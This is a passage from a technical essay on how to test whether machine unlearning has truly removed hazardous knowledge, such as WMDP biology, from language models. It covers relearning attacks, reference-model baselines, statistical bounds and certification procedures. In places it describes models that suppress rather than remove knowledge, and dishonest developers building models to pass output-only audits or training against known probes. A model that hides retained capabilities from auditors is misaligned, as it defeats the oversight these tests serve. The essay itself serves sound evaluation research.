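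Under the other principle, *downstream task awareness*, testers should use a model in the ways its users will, so they can't base a verdict only on the multiple-choice letters A to D. When Feng, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models, accuracy returned to its original level when they compared the letters' probabilities, but not when they compared the probabilities of the options' full text, particularly for NPO. They recommend that testers report leakage in every format.

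They also recommend measuring memorisation with the *adversarial compression ratio*, the length of a text divided by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. If the shortest prompt for a ten-token answer has five tokens, the ratio is 2. A prompt shorter than the answer cannot simply spell it out, so requiring a ratio above 1 limits prompt length enough to rule that out. On WMDP's biology questions, the median ratio was 2.5 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU.

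Those figures suggest that NPO made the answers harder to extract, but NPO seemed to make extraction easier when Feng, Xu and colleagues counted the answers that a sufficiently short prompt could produce. A ratio above 1 is also weak evidence on its own, because any competent model can complete a predictable English phrase from a short prompt.

### Subtracting the reference model's score

Relearning tests supply the forgotten answers on purpose, so a strict reading of minimal injection would forbid them. Defenders of these tests reasonably reply that evaluators can run the same test on the reference model and count only the difference between the two models, since both receive the same information.

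*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning in small image classifiers. After unlearning some atypical photographs of aeroplanes, each classifier still labelled about half of them correctly. Fine-tuning on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs, raised accuracy on them to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods. A classifier retrained without those photographs stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The recovery must therefore have come from information the unlearned models had kept, rather than from the retain set.

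On typical photographs, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one. A model trained on many ordinary aeroplanes recognises others it never trained on, so a tester with no reference model could mistake that recognition for a failure to forget.

The test's result also depends on what the tester subtracts. In this invented example, two unlearned models and a reference model answer four-choice questions before and after the same attack.

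| Model | Before | After | Gain | Final score minus reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 26% | 45% | 19 points | −1 point |
| Model B | 40% | 59% | 19 points | 13 points |
| Reference | 40% | 46% | 6 points | – |

The tester should compare final scores, as Siddiqui and colleagues do, because comparing gains makes Models A and B look as if they kept the same amount of hidden knowledge. Subtracting the reference model's gain doesn't help, since it leaves 13 points for each. Model B ends up above the reference model, which never saw the material, while Model A only climbs back to the reference model's level. Model A gained points because its developer had pushed its score down to guessing, below what harmless knowledge would support, and the attack reversed that.

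Papers often report the gain in score. Ataee and Triantafillou, for example, report a 30-point gain for Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU. Much of that gain probably comes from hidden knowledge. However, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues score about 40% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model pushed down to 25% could gain 15 points on those questions without recovering anything it was meant to forget.

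A tester who subtracts the reference model's score still needs an injection budget. If the tester trains both models on the test answers until each scores 100%, the difference is zero, however much the unlearned model had kept. Supplying too much knowledge can therefore make suppression look like removal, although the reference model prevents it from making real removal look like a failure.

### When there is no reference model

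A tester without a reference model has to compare the scores with guessing. In the invented example, guessing would score 25%, so Model A (45%), Model B (59%) and the reference model itself (46%) would all fail by a wide margin. A developer could pass only by making the model worse at the subject than one never trained on it.

Avoiding this is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did their pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. A reference model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about a hundred times as much as one of theirs. The reference model would also depend on the filter, which can remove harmless text. In one check, only 44% of the documents their word list caught were of the intended kind.

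Testers can instead choose questions for which they know how an ignorant model would score. That score is close to chance when the facts cannot be guessed from one another, as in Deeb and Roger's test, but such facts are hard to find in real subjects. A model that had never seen the test's invented birthdays beat guessing by six points, though luck could account for several of those points because Deeb and Roger usually take the best of 36 scores on sets of 157 questions.

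Removing the shortcuts also helps. When O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 biology questions that all three large models had answered from the options alone, one filtered model's score fell from 41% to 34%, closer to chance but still above it. When the models rated each option's text separately, the filtered ones scored no better than chance. In that format, chance is a reasonable substitute for a reference model.

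*FIT to Forget* (2026) builds an artificial reference model much as TOFU does, by fine-tuning on an invented retain set. For a series of deletion requests, it estimates the intermediate reference scores by linear interpolation between two measured scores. This makes the comparison practical, but only for facts learned in fine-tuning, which may be easier to unlearn than facts learned in pretraining.

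A randomly initialised network is the easiest reference to produce. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trains a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tunes it until it stops using some of the rules, and measures how fast it relearns them. At an intermediate stage of fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the deleted rules much faster than a random network learned them. After much longer fine-tuning, it relearned most of them more slowly. This baseline is too weak for a real language model, which would learn almost any new biology faster than a random network because it has already learned language.

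A tester could also write questions about invented viruses and laboratory methods, in the same style as the real ones and with the same kinds of wrong answers. No model can know the answers, so any score above chance after the attack would show how much the test's format and patterns contribute to the score. Measuring how much knowledge of ordinary biology helps with the real questions would still require a reference model.

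## How much a finite set of tests can certify

One failed test can refute a claim that a capability was removed, but it is less clear how much passed tests establish. If a model passes fifty tests, its developer may want to call the result a certificate, but a sceptic can reply that the next test may still refute the claim.

A finite set of tests can limit how often a model is likely to leak a capability in response to a given population of prompts. If 299 prompts drawn at random from that population produce no leak, the leak rate is at most 1% at 95% confidence. Failed attacks, however many, can't give a similar confidence level for the claim that no attack would succeed. Testers don't draw fine-tuning recipes at random from all those within an attacker's budget, and the claim concerns the best recipe, not the average one.

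### Invented facts and a known reference model

Researchers can check a test by running it on models whose history they know. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, published in July 2026, Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung created 45 such cases, using five random seeds for each of nine open models with at most 1.7 billion weights.

In each case, Yang and Yeung produced the original model by training a base model on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. The reference model had the same training without the four facts to forget. They then tried four or five unlearning methods on the original model, at four settings each, producing 820 candidates in all.

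Researchers often judge a candidate by how closely its predictions match the reference model's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung checked this criterion with paraphrases that were not used in training or unlearning. As a baseline, they used similar invented facts that no model had seen. Among candidates that met the criterion, the prediction error on the supposedly forgotten facts was 2.82 nats below the baseline, which means the right answers were about 17 times as probable as they would be in a model that had never learned them.

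The gap comes from how the methods work. Gradient ascent, NPO, and a method that trains the model to imitate the base model on the forget set mainly suppress the phrasings they train on. The paraphrase test excluded 77% to 87% of their candidates. Methods that edit the weights more directly, for example by subtracting the change that learning the facts produces, made the models fail on paraphrases too, but they damaged facts the models were meant to keep.

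### Thresholds that the reference model fails

Yang and Yeung had planned to certify any candidate that met three fixed requirements. First, the paraphrase test had to show no sign of the forgotten facts. Second, the error on the facts to keep had to be at most 0.5 nats. Third, the tester would retrain the candidate on the forgotten facts, and the retrained model had to differ from the original by at most 0.5 nats on everything else. This "round trip" relied on the theory that damage from clumsy unlearning outlasts the retraining.

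Only three of the 820 candidates passed, but this is not strong evidence against unlearning, because the thresholds were stricter than the training could reliably meet. The reference model passed in only 1 of the 45 cases. It met the paraphrase requirement in 43 cases, but the other two in only 11 and 7. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to keep, met the 0.5-nat limit on them in only four cases.

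To set better tolerances, Yang and Yeung took one case from each of the five model families and retrained its reference model three times. They measured how much the model's error on individual facts varied between runs and used the 90th percentile of that variation as the family's tolerance. The tolerances ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats. A candidate now had to pass the paraphrase test and stay within its family's tolerance on three measures: its distance from the reference model on the forgotten facts, its damage to the facts to keep, and its round-trip damage. This procedure certified at least one candidate in 15 cases and abstained in the other 30.

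The 15 are weaker than they seem. Of the 38 certified candidates, 29 came from the Qwen family, whose tolerance of 2.92 nats is larger than the 2.82-nat leak that discredited the usual criterion. Only four candidates remained certified when the strictest tolerance was applied to every family. Scaling the tolerance to the noise is reasonable if the aim is to match what retraining would give, but it makes the test easier for developers whose training is less reproducible.

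The certificates also lack a check on how quickly a candidate relearns the facts. Yang and Yeung had intended to include one, but their stored candidates lacked the necessary measurements. A certificate therefore shows that a candidate's outputs resemble the reference model's and that damage elsewhere is limited, but not that the facts would be as hard to restore as in the reference model.

### Questions that nobody asked

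For any finite list of questions, some model answers all of them as the reference model would but still holds the facts it was supposed to forget, so a tester who reads only the answers can't tell the two models apart. Yang and Yeung call this a finite-query impossibility, but they don't state or prove it as a theorem. In 12 of their 45 cases, models built to pass output-only tests passed them.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, prove a precise version. A tester asks $T$ questions and may choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. One system has unlearned the material and another has not. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the distributions of their answers to question $t$ differ by at most $\varepsilon_t$ in total variation. Then no rule for accepting or rejecting can accept one system more often than the other by more than

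$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

If every $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.001, the difference after a hundred questions is at most 9.5 percentage points, and a difference of 95 points requires almost 3,000 questions. If the answers have identical distributions, the difference is zero for any number of questions and any way of scoring them.

The impossibility argument applies to testers who see only outputs and can't rule out any kind of model. Yang and Yeung leave open what a tester could certify with access to the weights or knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The argument shows that a deceptive model exists but doesn't establish how often ordinary unlearning produces one. For an honest developer, the 2.82-nat leak is more worrying because it came from standard methods that nobody designed to fool the test.

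### Doing without the reference model

Few testers have a reference model, so Yang and Yeung also ask when a tester can choose a good candidate without one. Let $\tau$ be the reference model's error on the forgotten facts. Without that model, the tester can still measure each candidate's error on the forgotten facts, its round-trip result, and the original model's errors on never-learned facts. Call these measurements $X$. A candidate is adequate if it is within a fixed distance of the reference model and its error on the forgotten facts is at least $\tau$. Under two assumptions, some rule that uses only $X$ always picks an adequate candidate if and only if $X$ determines $\tau$.

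The proof has two cases. If $X$ determines $\tau$, the tester discards every candidate whose error is below $\tau$ and picks the one with the best round-trip result among the rest. If $X$ does not determine $\tau$, there are two situations that look the same to the tester but have different values of $\tau$. The rule picks the same candidate in both, and that candidate is inadequate in at least one of them.

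The first half assumes that the model with the best round-trip result is close to the reference model. The study's results cast some doubt on this. In the 15 cases with a certificate, the candidates chosen under the old thresholds had much less round-trip damage than those chosen under the new ones (0.17 against 0.77), but they were farther from the reference model on the forgotten facts (3.3 nats against 0.8).

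The second half assumes that no candidate is adequate in both situations. This is plausible if the two reference models are far apart. If they are nearly identical and $\tau$ differs by only 0.01 nats, one candidate could easily be adequate in both. The theorem also treats $\tau$ as a single number, although each retraining gave a slightly different value.

To determine $\tau$ from $X$, Yang and Yeung also rely on the condition that never-learned facts show how the reference model would perform on the forgotten ones. (As printed, the condition also equates the reference model's error on the forgotten facts with the *original* model's, which can't be right because the original model learned them.) The condition is reasonable for invented facts unrelated to anything else, but it fails when the retained data contain clues to the forgotten facts.

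TOFU shows this failure. Its reference model, trained without the forgotten authors, has an error of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the answers about them, because it has learned the style of such answers. The error on entirely new questions is about 8 nats. Successful unlearning would not raise the error that high, and the test excluded all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

Dangerous biology is probably like TOFU, because knowledge of ordinary biology helps even the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data to beat guessing on WMDP. Never-learned questions would give a tester the wrong baseline.

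A tester can at least find out which kind of fact is involved. To estimate the gap between the reference and original models, Yang and Yeung put the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and compare its error on the fact with the original model's. In a separate experiment that varied how easily the model could infer each fact, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true gap, but it did not predict how good the chosen candidate would be.

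### A test that cannot fail anyone

A pass is worthless if the test could not have produced a failure. The paraphrase test ranks $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ never-learned ones by how far the candidate's error on each differs from the base model's. If the candidate retains nothing, every arrangement of the two groups in the ranking is equally likely. There are $\binom{m+n}{m}$ arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is one divided by that number. A tester who examines $K$ candidates at an overall error rate of $\alpha$ can exclude the first only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/K$. The test can therefore exclude nobody unless

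$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Four forgotten and four never-learned facts can be arranged in 70 ways, but testing twenty candidates at the 5% level requires at least $20/0.05=400$ arrangements. Even a candidate that recites all four forgotten facts would therefore pass, and the test excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test excluded 498 candidates. Eight never-learned facts would have been enough to reach 400 arrangements. Adding never-learned facts takes little work, since the tester only has to run the existing models on them.

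The rule makes an exclusion possible, but not necessarily likely. Suppose a candidate retains three of the four facts perfectly and has truly lost the fourth, which ranks halfway up the 16 never-learned facts. The p-value is then $53/4845$, or 1.1%, well above the 0.25% limit for the first exclusion. The limit is looser for later exclusions, but the test would exclude this candidate only after excluding at least 16 of the other 19.

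Candidates that survive a test can also be far from the reference. Of the 322 candidates that the larger test did not exclude, only 28% could be shown to be within 0.93 nats (the median tolerance across the families) of the never-learned level. The median gap was 1.93 nats. A certificate therefore requires a test in which the developer must show that the gap is small.

### How many reference models

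The paraphrase test needs only one model because it compares facts within that model. A trade-off curve compares training histories, so each separately trained model provides only one observation.

If a test flags none of 20 reference models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A test with false-alarm rate $p$ would flag none of them with probability $(1-p)^{20}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches 13.9%. This calculation is the simplest case of the exact bound that *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) recommends for a test with a fixed threshold. The costs below use the earlier estimate of $47,000 to train one model with 6.9 billion weights.

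| Reference models, none flagged | False-alarm rate could be up to | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $141,000 |
| 20 | 14% | $940,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $2.8 million |
| 299 | 1% | $14 million |

Estimating the miss rate takes a similar number of unlearned models, each from its own training run. For large models this costs too much, so nobody can measure the low end of the curve, where a rare but unmistakable trace would show up. A tester could fit a bell curve to twenty scores and read off the 1% point, but this would assume that the bell shape holds where there are no observations.

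Bounding the whole curve requires even more models. The standard bound adds the same margin at every false-alarm rate, about 27 percentage points with 20 models. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 models. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore find such bounds unusable at very low false-alarm rates.

Testers often make their results less reliable by trying many thresholds and reporting the most favourable one. In simulations where Dorseuil and colleagues knew the true privacy loss, this practice produced lower bounds that exceeded the true value up to 19.4% of the time, although the stated confidence allowed only 5%. Choosing the threshold on one group of models and measuring the error on another removes the bias, but it leaves fewer models for measuring the error. If a tester splits 20 reference models in half and sees no false alarms in the ten used for measurement, the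 false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

Researchers have used large samples only with small models. Triantafillou and colleagues scored their unlearning competition using 512 retrained image classifiers, and their most careful later analysis required 1,024 in each of up to 20 experiments. They point out that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that with only ten runs, a standard pairwise audit gave a lower bound of zero on $\varepsilon$ even if it made no mistakes.

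One remedy is to randomize within a single training run. Dorseuil and colleagues describe privacy audits in which a coin toss decides whether each of several thousand planted examples goes into the training data. The auditor then guesses the tosses from the finished model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues adapted this idea to unlearning but still needed several runs, because each planted example gave a weaker signal. Such an audit also covers only the examples the developer planted.

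### Tests the developer has not seen

One problem with the usual criterion was that the unlearning methods had trained on the same phrasings the test used. TOFU has this flaw by design. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common framework for comparing unlearning methods, points out that TOFU scores models on questions from their training data, and uses paraphrases instead.

Yang and Yeung set aside a pool of question templates that they used only once, after fixing the design of the test. They plan to publish a cryptographic hash of the pool, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the questions. On questions from this pool, the paraphrase test flagged the original model in all 45 cases and passed the reference model in 44.

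Sealed questions also restore the statistical argument for output tests. If the developer hands over the model before anyone draws the questions, the result holds for the whole pool they come from. Timing matters for a hosted model too. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), on fairness audits, notes that a company can manipulate an audit more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any. An auditor running internal tests has more to hide than the questions. In the audit Zhou and colleagues propose for image classifiers, the auditor also withholds the comparison data and the pass mark until the provider has submitted the model.

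A secret test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers can learn something even from a "pass" or "fail" result. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that entrants in their competition improved their methods using the contest's own score, just as a developer can train against a known probe. If a test wrongly passes a bad model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, a developer who submits 20 different bad models has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The auditor should count submissions and either tighten the threshold with each one or draw new questions.

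### The right to answer "uncertified"

Yang and Yeung's procedure can decline to give a verdict for different reasons. The test may have too few facts to exclude any candidate, as in the version with four never-learned facts. The reference level may be impossible to work out, as with TOFU. Or no candidate may come close enough to the reference model, as in the 30 cases without a certificate. In each of those 30 cases, a procedure that always had to choose would have named the closest candidate, even though it wasn't close enough.

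If a regulator lets developers release uncertified models on the same terms as certified ones, developers gain by running weak tests, because a weak test never produces a failure. When deciding on release, the regulator should therefore treat an uncertified model like one that failed, even though nobody has shown that it retains any of the capability. This rule penalizes honest developers who may have done everything right but lack a usable reference model. Researchers could estimate how often that would happen by running newly retrained reference models through the procedure and counting how many it fails to certify.

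### Evidence about how the model was made

A tester who knows how the developer made a model can rule out many of the models that the impossibility argument allows. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proves that a formal guarantee of unlearning must depend on some such knowledge, unless the unlearning method in effect retrains the model. If a proof worked for every possible training algorithm, the method would give nearly the same result starting from a blank model, with every weight at zero, as from the trained one, so it would make almost no use of the trained model.

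Zhou and colleagues list several sources of such evidence, including records that let an auditor replay the training, cryptographic proofs, and signals planted in the data beforehand. Most require the developer to prepare before training begins, so they can't be used for models that already exist.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that dishonest providers could pass both main kinds of verification while keeping the information. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes a provider who controls the whole training process and can alter the logs afterwards. To address that suspicion, a developer could deposit hashes of the data and the intermediate models with an outside body during training. The hashes would make later changes detectable, but they would not prove that the original records were true.

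An outside body could also carry out the unlearning itself, using a published method and settings. The tester would then know that the model is an ordinary product of that method, and could use error rates measured on other models made the same way. So far those measurements come mostly from small models. Yang and Yeung's round-trip selection never picked a candidate made by gradient ascent or NPO in 45 cases, but those cases involve only nine base models. If the cases were independent, the true rate of such picks could still be as high as 6.4%. If results for the same base model tend to agree, so that there are effectively only nine observations, it could be as high as 28%.
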